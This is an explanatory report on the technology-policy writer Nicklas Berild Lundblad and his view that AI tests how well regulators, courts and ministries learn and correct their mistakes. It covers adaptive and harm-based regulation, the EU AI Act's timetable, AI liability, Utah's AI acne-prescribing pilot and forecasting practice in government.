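# Nicklas Berild Lundblad on how institutions can learn to govern AI

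## Who Lundblad is and what he claims about AI and institutions

Nicklas Berild Lundblad is a Swedish technology-policy expert who has spent most of his career running public policy for technology companies, including Google, Stripe and DeepMind. He writes the newsletter *Unpredictable Patterns*, and often writes about how law and public institutions cope with technology that changes faster than they do. Together, his essays support the view that artificial intelligence tests how well institutions learn, and that the governments, courts and agencies that notice their mistakes early and correct them will do best.

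Lundblad has a BA in philosophy, a master's degree in information-technology law and a doctorate in informatics, the study of information systems and how people use them, according to Biteback Publishing's author page, *Nicklas Berild Lundblad* (2026). He spent 13 years at Google, more than five of them as the vice-president responsible for policy in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to the OECD's speaker biography, *Nicklas Lundblad* (2023). He then ran technology policy at the payments company Stripe before moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as head of global policy. Impact CEE's conference biography, *Nicklas Lundblad* (2023), also lists a vice-presidency at the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce in 2009 and four books on technology and law.

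He has since left DeepMind. Biteback lists all three company posts in the past tense. Politecnico di Torino's *Anticipatory Learning and AI* (2026), the notice for an online seminar on 27 April 2026, describes him as an independent writer, researcher and public policy expert. Neither page gives a date for his departure, so he left at some point between the 2023 biographies and the seminar. He is also a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, whose profile of him, CEPA's *Nicklas Lundblad*, still lists him at DeepMind. His other work includes the podcast *Regulate Tech*, with the former Facebook policy executive Richard Allan, and a new book, *The Future Habit*.

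Lundblad is a policy executive whose field is law and government, not AI alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. For about two decades he represented technology companies to governments, which gives him an interest in how governments regulate those companies. The OECD AI policy site's profile *Nicklas Lundblad* lists him as a "Business" member of its expert groups on AI risk and AI futures, and calls him an angel investor, meaning someone who puts his own money into young companies. Such firms benefit from the argument that early, detailed rules tend to fail. But he made a version of that argument in 2000, before he worked for any of them, so his employers can't fully explain why he holds it. Timbro, a Swedish free-market think tank, published that version, which suggests that he sympathized with such firms before they paid him.

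### The newsletter

*Unpredictable Patterns* began around 2020. Reletter's mid-2026 directory entry lists 178 issues, all free, on a weekly schedule. The actual pace is a little slower, since the numbered essays went from 131 in August 2025 to 153 in April 2026, about one every week and a half. Most issues are letters that open with "Dear reader", follow two or three ideas for a few pages and close with Lundblad's first name. He describes the newsletter as "Learning about things, in an unstructured way".

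In about two months between May and July 2025, Lundblad published essays in *Unpredictable Patterns* on liability for AI, the future of privacy, the return of filing, authors' moral rights and the turn to national security (Lundblad, 2025). He also wrote one with Yannis Mastrogeorgiou on whether machines can wonder, and posted a Swedish talk on national sovereignty and a software tool for searching the interests of members of the UK Parliament there.

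Lundblad's essays are exploratory, and he often says when he starts to speculate. In *Victory and other failures*, an essay on what companies can learn from military strategy, he follows an analogy between armies and firms until it stops working, says so, and tells readers to study where analogies break down. He does not set out a single doctrine of institutional learning in one place.

### The claim, step by step

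The claim that AI is a test institutions pass or fail is an interpretation of Lundblad's work. He comes closest to stating it in the abstract for the Turin seminar, where he calls AI "more than anything a technology that augments learning of all kinds", but that sentence is about what AI can do for people who want to learn, including people who want to think about the future. The interpretation relies on three terms from economics and political science. The everyday examples that follow are not his.

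A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, such as electricity, computing or AI. Electricity heats a baker's oven, lights a hospital ward and moves a tram, so a change in its price or reliability affects all three.

Institutional adaptation means that an organisation changes its rules, skills or structure in response to what it learns. For example, a public library adapts when it moves its opening hours to the evening because its staff see that most borrowers come after work.

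State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including the staff, information and authority it needs to do so. A city with two inspectors, for example, lacks the capacity to enforce a strict hygiene rule in three thousand restaurants. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond notes in *State capacity, democracy and current global challenges* that scholars dispute the concept and often confuse it with the quality of governance. Under this narrow definition, a government can have plenty of capacity and use it to enforce a bad rule for decades, so adaptation needs a separate term. The Oxford Internet Institute connects the two by treating the development of learning capabilities as a question of state capacity.

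With those terms in hand, the claim has four steps. Lundblad states some of them himself, and others have to be supplied.

1. AI changes many activities at once. Lundblad states this. In *The social design of cognition* (April 2026) he objects to the habit of discussing AI as substitution, with a machine doing the thinking that a person used to do and the thinking itself staying the same. He expects cognition to change in kind. People will hold knowledge that no one can explain. Ideas will pass easily from one form to another, as when Google's NotebookLM turns a paper into a podcast. Humans and AI agents will also think together in many more arrangements than before. In *Human judgment and artificial intelligence* (August 2025) he names law, health and education as sectors that will have to rebuild the way they make decisions.

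2. No one can list the effects in advance. Lundblad comes close to this without quite writing it. He says that the growing number of arrangements will make thinking more volatile, and that some technologies will pass beyond anyone's understanding. It is a short inference from there to a legislature that cannot draw up a complete list of consequences. In the notes to a podcast episode of November 2024, Allan and Lundblad, in *AI technology diffusion and our future appetite*, pose a related problem, that of regulating both for what exists and for what is coming, and ask whether AI is "efficiency or innovation". The answer bears on this step. If AI only makes familiar tasks cheaper, most existing rules still fit; if it creates new activities, many will not.

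3. Rules written once will therefore fit badly. Lundblad argues this at length about the internet, in his book of 2000. Its extension to AI is supplied.

4. The outcome then depends on how fast institutions notice errors and correct them. This conclusion is supplied, and the closest support is an argument about companies. In *Victory and other failures*, which dates from soon after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Lundblad takes from the strategist Edward Luttwak the maxim that "victory misleads, defeat educates". An organisation that keeps winning treats all its habits as proven, including the bad ones. Strong competition helps because it produces what he calls micro-defeats, small losses that direct adaptation before a large one arrives.

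Lundblad gives online platforms as an example of organisations that fail to learn. He writes that they tend to ignore controversial content at first, then give in to pressure and act too late, doing either too much or too little. They have repeated this pattern so reliably that their critics can plan around it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from companies to governments. A company that misreads its market loses customers to a rival, and its managers can learn from the loss. A ministry or a court seldom has a rival, so its small defeats have to come from appeals, audits, elections or the press, which are slower and easier to explain away. Lundblad's essay on victory does not address this difference. It advises companies and their policy staff, noting for example that influencing a law costs much less at the start of the process than at the end.

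In *The social design of cognition*, Lundblad himself proposes a different standard from speed of correction. He calls it Weil's principle, after the French philosopher Simone Weil: "Cognition should be configured so as to maximize human agency." He means it to guide both the use of AI inside organisations and the regulation of AI as a whole. In a footnote he concedes that it leaves open whose agency counts, the individual's or the group's, and over what period, and says that he wants those political questions to stay in view. A tax office that let software find and fix its errors overnight would correct them quickly, but it would fail Weil's principle if its officials no longer understood or chose anything. So the reading holds only if the people in an institution do a good part of the learning.

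### The internet in 2000

In *Technotopias*, Lundblad (2000) analyzed the problems with fixed rules for an earlier technology, the internet. The book grew out of a Timbro seminar on Napster, the music-sharing service, and the first of its five essays is about whether the internet can be regulated. He distinguishes legislation from regulation, by which he means steering that has actual effects. A parliament can always pass laws about the internet, but he finds four obstacles to those laws having an effect.

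Lundblad argues that the number of things people can do keeps growing. To apply a rule, a lawyer describes an act precisely and then decides whether the rule covers it. This works while the range of possible acts is fairly stable. Lundblad draws two curves for that range, one that levels off and one that grows exponentially, and remarks that legislators must hope for the first. His evidence for the second is the mobile phone, which people were already using to trade shares, read news and pay for goods. If growth is exponential, there are more and more cases that a rule only partly covers, and people begin to disregard it altogether. He thought Sweden's Personal Data Act of 1998 had perhaps reached this point within two years.

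Another is the slowness of lawmaking, which he puts half-seriously as a formula in a footnote. Let f₁ be the phenomenon that lawmakers want to regulate and f₂ the essentially different thing it turns into, which the rules do not touch. Then

time to write rules for f₁ > time for f₁ to become f₂

and the rules are out of date on the day they enter into force. He says "always" in the footnote and retreats in the main text, where he accepts that some phenomena hold still long enough to regulate. His best example also points the other way. Swedish lawmakers wrote an act on electronic bulletin boards that took effect in 1998, when bulletin boards were already in decline. Because they had worded it broadly, it applied to many ordinary websites and required their owners to keep an overview of everything that visitors posted. Lundblad concludes that a law which reaches too far is more dangerous than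 one which is merely obsolete. As far as he knew, no one had ever applied the act.

Lundblad's "noise theorem", which he presents as informal, holds that every information system has a boundary beyond which an average piece of information is worth less than the time it takes to find it. Past that boundary, enforcing a rule can cost more than the rule is worth. He guessed from the growth in web pages that controlling online content would be next to impossible by June 2001, and he doubted that software could help. That forecast has not held up well. Search engines, including the one built by his later employer, made it easy to find a page, and YouTube now checks uploads automatically against copyright holders' files. His point about cost still holds, because someone has to pay for the checking and deal with its mistakes.

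The last obstacle is that there is no one to hold responsible. Lundblad retells a story that Peter Harter told at a 1999 conference in Berkeley. The French government wanted a back door in the encryption that Netscape's web browser used. Harter said he had told the officials that Netscape could add one to its own version, but that this would achieve nothing because a loose collective of programmers developed the protocol. Someone would soon release a version without the back door, he said, and websites would prefer that one. The French reportedly dropped the request.

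Lundblad carries much of this into his essays on AI. He still thinks that technology multiplies possible actions faster than anyone can describe them, and he still rejects determinism. In 2000 he wrote that technology gives people room to act and does not steer them, and he answered the question about regulating the internet with "if we want". In 2026 he asks for a new politics of how people think together, which also assumes that they have a choice.

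Lundblad's confidence about where power will end up has changed. In *Technotopias*, he argues that communication technology gives individuals power whether or not anyone plans it, and he calls their inability to stop themselves from gaining it a "pleasant powerlessness". He was still arguing for technology in 2013. The editor of the Timbro collection *Trendspaning*, by Ludvigsson, Lundblad and Iwarson, summarises his essay as a warning that the cost of technology scepticism rises exponentially as the world fills with data. By 2026, he describes human agency as a resource that people should manage more carefully and that a badly arranged system of humans and machines can use up. This gives institutions a task they hardly had in *Technotopias*, where slow lawmaking was mostly a problem for lawmakers. Even then, he acknowledged that some of the slowness was deliberate, to protect against hasty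 decisions. Anyone who wants institutions to correct themselves faster has to decide how much of that protection to give up.

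## How regulators can act while they are still learning

On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2024, Lundblad, who then worked at the company, told the mathematician Hannah Fry that regulators should target particular harms, use other tools besides legislation and revise their rules as evidence comes in. Google DeepMind describes his focus as "adaptability and evidence-based policymaking" in the episode description, *The Balancing Act* (2024), and adds in its notes to the video version that he prefers reducing harm to "outright bans". A blog post, dasarpai's *The Balancing Act*, paraphrases the main points of his answers. Lundblad was speaking on his employer's podcast, so it is hard to separate his views from the company's.

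### Four tools and four experiments

In the interview Lundblad kept the distinction he had made in 2000 between legislation and regulation. He took the wider meaning of regulation from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* names four forces that steer behavior: law, markets, social norms and architecture (here, the technical design of a system). All four can be used against fraud with cloned voices, though this example is not Lundblad's. A parliament can raise the penalty, but that does little against a caller in another country. A developer can build a hidden watermark into the audio its software makes. Banks that have to refund victims have a reason to delay unusual transfers, and a family can agree on a password for emergencies.

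Looking at all four forces is part of a socio-technical approach, which means governing a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. According to dasarpai, Lundblad linked this approach to the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that all use of technology is an exercise of power. On that view, a regulator has to ask who is using a model and on whom. The same model can draft a school's newsletter and a scammer's script, and a rule about the model alone would treat both uses alike. Lundblad wanted rules about harms instead.

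Fry objected that governments do regulate some technologies directly, and named plutonium and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Plutonium is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and few people have a legitimate use for it, so controlling the material makes sense. Most uses of a language model are safe and legitimate. But if a model could walk an amateur through making a weapon, there would be some case for controlling the model itself, because a rule that applied only after someone had misused it would come too late. The disagreement is over how many AI capabilities are that dangerous.

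She also asked whether regulating harms means knowing them in advance, what makes it hard to set a bar for safety, and why, if the uncertainty is unavoidable, companies should build the technology at all. Setting a bar is hard partly because tests can find failures, but no finite number of them can show that a system which accepts any text will never fail. A regulator who demands proof of safety before release will therefore approve nothing, while waiting for proof of harm may mean waiting for a disaster. There is also a trade-off, because a filter strict enough to stop more harmful requests will block more harmless ones too. Lundblad's answer, in dasarpai's paraphrase, is to weigh the risks of each application against its possible rewards, especially in areas such as health care and climate change.

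He described the different national approaches as experiments from which everyone will learn. According to the 2024 interview, the European Union had chosen one law for all sectors, with stricter rules for riskier uses, while the United States left AI mostly to the regulators of each sector. China focused on algorithms that spread information and their effects on society. The United Kingdom had not yet settled on an approach but seemed likely to end up closer to the American one.

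Calling this an experiment is generous, because no one assigned the four places their rules at random, and they differ in wealth, courts and politics as well as in AI policy. Companies also sell much the same models everywhere, so a European rule can change products in the United States and make the comparison less clear. China's government wants different things from its rules, so a success there might count as a failure elsewhere. Governments also do not always treat their laws as trials, and politicians who have promoted a law as an example for the world have little reason to look for its faults. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, a 2025 article on the EU's AI Act, quotes the Council of the EU celebrating the Act as a law that "can set a global standard".

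### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, explained why regulators find it hard to time their rules. Early on, a technology is easy to steer but no one knows its effects. By the time people can see them, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that it is hard to steer. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the problem as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

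A government can try to escape the dilemma by forecasting better or by keeping its choices easy to change. Collingridge held that no one can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, so he advised making decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. Lundblad follows this approach in preferring to test models and build up standards in small steps. The dilemma remains, because firms and users build their habits around provisional rules too. Genus and Stirling review Collingridge's work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, focusing on responsibility and accountability. A regulator who plans to make corrections has to settle both, including who is in charge of noticing mistakes.

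### The learning cycle

In a feedback loop, officials use the observed effects of a rule to revise it. This report reconstructs the loop as five steps, although Lundblad does not set it out this way. The loop can break down at any step. Cloned-voice fraud is again the example.

The regulator first chooses a harm specific enough to count, such as "money lost by people over 65 to callers with cloned voices" rather than "AI fraud". But victims are often ashamed and do not report the crime, and the police may file it under ordinary telephone fraud. The regulator then has no data and attends to the most visible harm before the largest.

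Next, the regulator has to choose an instrument. If it picks the watermark, someone has to be responsible, but responsibility can easily end up with no one because the developer of the voice model, the company that built an app on it, the telephone network and the bank can each point to another. Honest developers would add the watermark, but fraudsters would look for software without one. French officials found much the same with Netscape's encryption.

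The measure should track the harm itself. If officials count watermarked files, the number will rise whether or not people lose less money. Lundblad suggested in the interview that the speed at which AI spreads through society and the economy is a partial measure of good regulation. Adoption does matter, since a rule that keeps a useful tool out of hospitals hurts patients. But cigarettes and leaded petrol also spread quickly, and a regulator who watched only adoption would have counted both as successes for decades. Regulators therefore also need to count injuries.

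Regulators need a comparison to tell whether a rule worked. If every developer has to add the watermark on the same day and fraud then falls by a fifth, the cause could be the watermark, a police operation or a new warning from the banks. A regulator can get a control group by running a regulatory experiment, in which officials apply a rule to some regions or firms first and measure the results before extending it. Some people will object that the delay leaves the other regions unprotected.

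Finally, the regulator revises the rule, if it has the power. An agency can usually rewrite a rule it wrote, but if the details are in a statute, it has to ask a legislature that may have turned to other issues. Revision also depends on state capacity, because it takes staff who understand what they observe. Larsson (2025), in *Flexibly unpredictable*, reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, which he describes as regulating a moving target, and stresses the need for structures that supply skill.

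### The AI Act and the speed of AI

The AI Act shows how slow the first turn of the cycle can be. Neither this example nor the Utah one that follows is Lundblad's. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months later. ChatGPT came out about halfway through, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to a text designed around specific uses. Schrepel, in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, takes this late addition as proof that no one can predict what a new generation of models will do. It is also evidence that legislators could still revise their draft.

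Most of the Act's duties did not apply when it entered into force. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Job applicants would have waited just over 63 months after the Act was proposed for these protections under the original timetable, and up to 79 months under the Commission's dates. The Commission proposed the delay before anyone had observed the high-risk rules in practice, largely because the technical standards companies need to comply were late.

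AI capabilities can change a great deal in much less time. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The Act took almost five times as long to go from proposal to entry into force.

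That is a fair measure of how much one ability can change during one legislative process, but it is poor evidence about harm. Harm depends on who has the model, what they connect it to, how many people it reaches and which safeguards are in place, and a puzzle score doesn't measure any of these. Scores also depend on the setup used to run the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in another post that month.

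So parliaments need not legislate five times faster. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an essay in a Harvard law journal, argues that law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, because restraint protects freedom and equal justice. A middle course is for a legislature to pass a general law slowly and let an agency change the details. The AI Act does some of this by allowing the Commission to add uses to the high-risk list without a new statute. The agency could then treat a jump in a benchmark score as a reason for an inspection.

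### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is running the kind of experiment that Lundblad's approach seems to favour. Since 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

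The design has a good deal to recommend it. Most mistakes with a skin cream are mild and patients can stop using it, and the state gives the system more freedom only after someone has looked at its work. But 500 patients is a small number for finding rare harms. If a harm strikes a share p of patients, independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one case among n patients is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

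and that gives the following figures.

| How often the harm occurs | Chance of a case in 100 patients | In 500 | In 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

A harm that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not appear before the weekly sampling begins. After that, the chance of seeing it depends on the size of the sample. If the physician checked one prescription in ten, the 3,000 checks in the last column would require about 30,000 patients.

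The table also assumes that the physician recognises every harm, which is optimistic. A severe allergic reaction comes after the prescription, so a review of the paperwork will not find it unless someone contacts the patient. The same is true if a patient becomes pregnant while using a cream that doctors advise against in pregnancy. A spot that looks like acne may occasionally be something more serious, and a physician who sees the same photographs as the software may make the same error. Harm is also harder to rule out in small groups. If 25 of the 500 patients have very dark skin and none of them comes to harm, the true rate of harm in that group could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Medicines regulators have long had this difficulty with drug trials, so they keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

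Lundblad would probably object to the physician's role as well. In an August 2025 issue of *Unpredictable Patterns*, he tells readers to "ditch" the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", because such systems only expose a person to a decision. He wants systems that make people exercise judgment, and suggests "Solomonic" AI, which would put the person in the position of a judge who has to decide. In Utah, this could mean having the physician write down a treatment before seeing the software's choice. That would take more time, but it would also let the state compare the physician's choices with the software's, which simple approval does not.

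### Licensing, early powers and slow adoption

Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell (2024), in *When code isn't law*, want more control before release than Lundblad does. They accept that no one can audit a deep-learning system line by line, because its behaviour comes from training and not from rules an engineer wrote. They still recommend the model that governments use for aviation and nuclear power, in which an expert agency has consolidated authority, issues licences, demands disclosures and can intervene quickly. This would fix several parts of the learning cycle at once, because an agency that can refuse a licence can insist on data and change the conditions, and everyone knows who is responsible. The difficulty is deciding what standard a system must meet to get a licence. Aviation agencies know what a safe wing is partly because they spent decades investigating crashes, and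 an AI agency would have to issue its first licences without that experience. It too would have to learn on the job, though with much more power. Licensing seems hard to justify for an acne tool and best suited to the few models that could do severe damage.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advocates "radical optionality", in which governments build up powers and channels of information early so that they can act later if they need to. This fits Lundblad's approach better than licensing does. It also fills a gap in his approach, because a regulator who waits for evidence without any right to collect it will keep waiting. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes a related case for building the machinery that produces rules as well as the rules themselves. She examines registers for the most advanced models, registration and identification for AI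 agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions with limited supervision), and regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets. A register costs little and gives officials a contact. Powers built for an emergency could be used for something else, so they need limits from the beginning.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the urgency. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital, for example, has to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and settle who is liable before a new model changes much on the ward. If they are right, regulators have more time than the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, and they should watch what organisations do with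 AI more closely than what it can do in tests. This supports Lundblad's harm-based approach for most of the economy. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a lone criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to change. The three also urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence, so their argument does not justify inaction.

### Delay and irreversible harm

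"Adaptive" regulation can be a polite name for no regulation. A company that opposes a rule can always ask for another study, and it often holds the data the study would need. Lundblad's own record makes the suspicion reasonable. In his essay on victory for *Unpredictable Patterns*, he told corporate policy staff that compliance structures often cost much more than self-regulation. In the interview two years ago, he warned that immediate, restrictive rules for the most advanced models might stifle innovation. Fry mentioned that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had suggested governments should regulate such models in a couple of years, and asked, "Why not now?"

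A commentary in Lawfare makes a serious argument for patience. It maintains that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that today's mistakes will become obstacles that outlast the technology they were meant for. It recommends laws that expire. An expiry date is a check on a legislature that acts too early, but it does nothing about a company that gains from waiting. To address that, basic duties such as reporting serious incidents have to start on a fixed date, and a firm that wants an exemption has to produce the evidence for it. Lundblad's own views point in this direction. He accepted self-regulation only together with transparency, external audits and government oversight, and he said that clear rules can spur innovation, as emissions standards did for electric cars. An adaptive policy is easy to distinguish from delay if it imposes a binding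 duty now, sets a date for review and makes an official answerable for it.

The objection about irreversible harm is more serious, because the learning cycle assumes that regulators will get another chance. A regulator can withdraw a bad prescribing rule, but a developer can't retrieve every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them. Revising a policy after an engineered epidemic would also be too late to prevent the harm. In such cases, the micro-defeats that Lundblad values in business would have to come from something other than the harm itself.

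The best reply is to sort decisions by whether people can undo them. Regulators can experiment with reversible decisions. Before an irreversible one, they should ask for evidence and learn from near misses, simulated attacks and tests on models that only a few people can use. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable also counts against irreversible steps. But waiting can do permanent harm too, as when a patient dies before a useful treatment arrives, so regulators also have to justify caution case by case.

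Someone still has to do the sorting, under the same uncertainty as everything else. Regulators can learn from a near miss only about disasters that resemble it. A licence or a temporary ban is therefore easier to defend for the small class of models that might cause irreversible harm than for AI in general. A regulator can accept this and still do most of its work as Lundblad recommends.

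## How courts, governments and international bodies might change

Other officials besides regulators have to learn about AI. Judges decide who pays when it causes harm, ministries have to plan for it, and diplomats negotiate agreements about it. Lundblad wrote three essays on AI and the law in early summer 2025. He has also co-written a book about planning for the future and signed a national AI plan for Sweden.

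### Liability for a bad purchase

In *The varieties of AI-liability* (May 2025), Lundblad discusses who should pay when AI causes harm. In the subtitle, he mentions the many possible liability regimes, a redesign of legal insurance and "a CDA 230 for AI". Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. An equivalent for AI could protect developers from lawsuits over what their models produce. It is unclear from the subtitle whether he wants one. The example that follows and the account of how courts would learn from it are not his.

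A café owner tells an AI agent to keep the kitchen stocked with nut-free pesto at the lowest price. The usual brand sells out, and the agent buys a cheaper one that contains cashews. A customer with a nut allergy ends up in hospital and sues both the café and the company that sells the agent.

The lawsuit can produce information that other people can use. The customer's lawyers can demand the agent's logs, which outsiders would otherwise never see, and the judge has to decide whether the company was careless. American judges sometimes reason with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. It treats a defendant as negligent for leaving out a precaution if

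B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Say that checking ingredients costs one cent per order and a severe reaction costs $100,000. If a wrong substitution injures someone once in 100 million orders, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent per order, and skipping the check is reasonable. But suppose the logs contain earlier complaints that put the rate at one in two million. The expected loss is then five cents, and the company was negligent. The next company that skips the check can't easily claim that nobody knew of the danger, and its insurer may demand the check before renewing its policy. No legislature had to think of pesto in advance.

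This often fails before a judge decides anything. Most civil cases settle, and many of the settlements are confidential, so their figures never become public. If a case goes to trial, the company may say that no one could have foreseen such an odd chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this defence would put responsibility in the wrong place. It would also reward developers for not understanding their own systems.

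*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, in the ALI Adviser, reports that many legal scholars think victims will rarely be able to prove negligence because AI decisions are opaque. Mainstream theory would then favour strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. The article objects that this theory ignores how much the cost of compensating people through insurance would rise if liability were wider. Under strict liability, the company also has a good reason to find out what went wrong, but the court no longer has to, so other companies may never learn the cause. A broad immunity like Section 230 would be worse for learning, since a judge could dismiss the claim before anyone saw the AI system's logs.

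Courts also need a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay, which makes liability a poor tool for disasters. California has relied more on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the state's law S.B. 53 requires large developers to report risks and safeguards and, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, does not focus on making them liable for harm. Officials can get those reports before anyone is hurt.

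### Models, orchestration and concepts

Lundblad's *Regulating orchestration* (June 2025) is about what the law should regulate. Orchestration is the arrangement of several models, tools and people into one system. He recommends in the subtitle preserving human judgment, tracking new patterns of orchestration and giving up "the ontology of 'models'", which means no longer treating the model as the basic unit. Much current law does treat it that way. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

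The café example shows why it matters which unit a rule covers. Suppose one model searches for products, another compares them and a third places the order. The first passes on "pesto, vegetarian, 1 kg" but drops the words "nut-free". Each model may work as its developer promised, but part of the instruction is lost in the handoff between them. *How to Count AIs* describes the same difficulty in assigning liability, because a "single" agent is often made up of instances of several models, and a court first has to work out which AI did the harm. A rule about orchestration could instead make the company that assembled the system responsible for preserving the instruction from one model to the next, and require the café owner's approval for any substitution.

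Companies can rearrange their systems in an afternoon, so an official list of approved patterns would soon become outdated, as Sweden's bulletin-board act did. A general duty on whoever assembles and sells the system would probably last longer. It also seems unwise to stop regulating models altogether, because a model that can help someone make a weapon brings that ability into every system that uses it.

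The last of the legal essays, *Thingamahjig psychology, law, concept and agents* (July 2025), suggests in its subtitle that how agents form concepts, and how consistent and stable those concepts are, might be key to regulating agents. His argument in 2000 that lawyers apply a rule by describing an act and deciding whether the rule covers it helps explain why. The café owner's instruction depends on what the agent counts as "nut-free". If the agent rejects cashews on Monday but accepts them on Tuesday because a seller worded the label differently, neither the owner nor a court can rely on the instruction. A regulator could test for this by giving an agent the same 200 products under several descriptions and counting how often its answers change.

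Such a test would miss an agent that is consistently wrong. Too much stability is also a problem, because courts adapt partly by changing what words like "reasonable" cover. An agent whose concepts never changed would keep applying the old meaning after a court had altered it. Developers would need a way to update concepts deliberately and record when they did.

### Whether existing law is enough

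Much of general law already applies to the café. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use the law about people who act on behalf of others to identify problems with AI agents, and ask how computer science can solve them. Courts have long applied that law when an assistant buys the wrong thing, considering what authority the assistant had and what the seller could reasonably believe. But software can't owe damages or lose a job as a human assistant can, so courts still have to find a person or company responsible for it.

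*Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, makes the broadest case for leaving the law as it is. "Fraud is still fraud", he writes, and "Harm is still harm." He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that lawmakers lack the detailed, changing knowledge that good rules would need, and that large companies have the most to gain from shaping those rules. Agencies also avoid changing regulations because the procedures have become so burdensome, a problem he calls ossification. He accepts some new law if it is "rare, modest, and general".

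This is close to Lundblad's position in 2000, and ossification is a problem for anyone who expects agencies to keep revising their rules. Dickinson and Lundblad probably differ over concepts. Dickinson expects judges to fit AI into categories they already have, while Lundblad's subtitles suggest that "model" and perhaps "agent" are poor categories. Dickinson's view works well for the café, where the injury is obvious and the defendants are nearby, but less well when an agent overcharges a million people by a dollar each, because few will notice and hardly any will sue.

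Judges also need evidence to apply general law, and nobody may have kept it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the proposed AI AGENT Act in the United States would require agents to act under documented, limited and revocable authorization from the user and to keep records of what they do. The act would mostly help judges apply existing law.

### Foresight in a ministry

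A ministry has to plan how many staff and computers it will need without waiting for lawsuits. In Sweden, the AI Commission (2024), whose eleven members included Lundblad, found that responsibility for AI was scattered across many ministries and that no one led it effectively. Sweden had fallen from 17th to 25th place in an international AI index in one year and ranked 57th for government strategy. The commission was due to report in July 2025 but finished in November 2024 because it thought the matter was urgent. It made 75 proposals, according to the Government of Sweden's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government* (2024). Because the plan is a committee's work, it is only indirect evidence of Lundblad's own views.

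The commission wanted stronger central leadership, but it also liked the "principle of action", under which agencies act early even when they lack information. Sweden's civil contingencies agency had suggested the principle after studying three crises. An agency following it might start a small trial without waiting for instructions. Central leadership could get in the way of such trials, and 290 municipalities will discover more by trying different things than by following one plan. The commission acknowledged that Sweden's decentralised model has many advantages, but argued that rapid technological change may still warrant clear central governance.

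People who have practised thinking about the future find it easier to act early on little information. In *The Future Habit* (February 2026), Lundblad and David Skelton offer a method for such practice that uses predictions, pre-mortems, scenarios, storytelling and AI. Skelton introduces the book in *IP39*, an issue of his newsletter, by claiming that the world is more uncertain than at any time since the Second World War. He and Lundblad want foresight, the organised study of possible futures, to become a regular habit. The following example of how a ministry might practise it is not theirs.

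Officials at a social-insurance ministry expect people to start using AI agents to appeal against benefit decisions. The ministry receives 10,000 appeals a year. Each official privately writes down the probability that it will receive more than 15,000 in 2027, along with forecasts on several dozen other questions that have clear answers and dates. Early in 2028 the ministry gives each forecast a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

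(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the official gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If appeals pass 15,000, an official who said 80% scores 0.04 and one who said 20% scores 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who does worse than that on average has added nothing.

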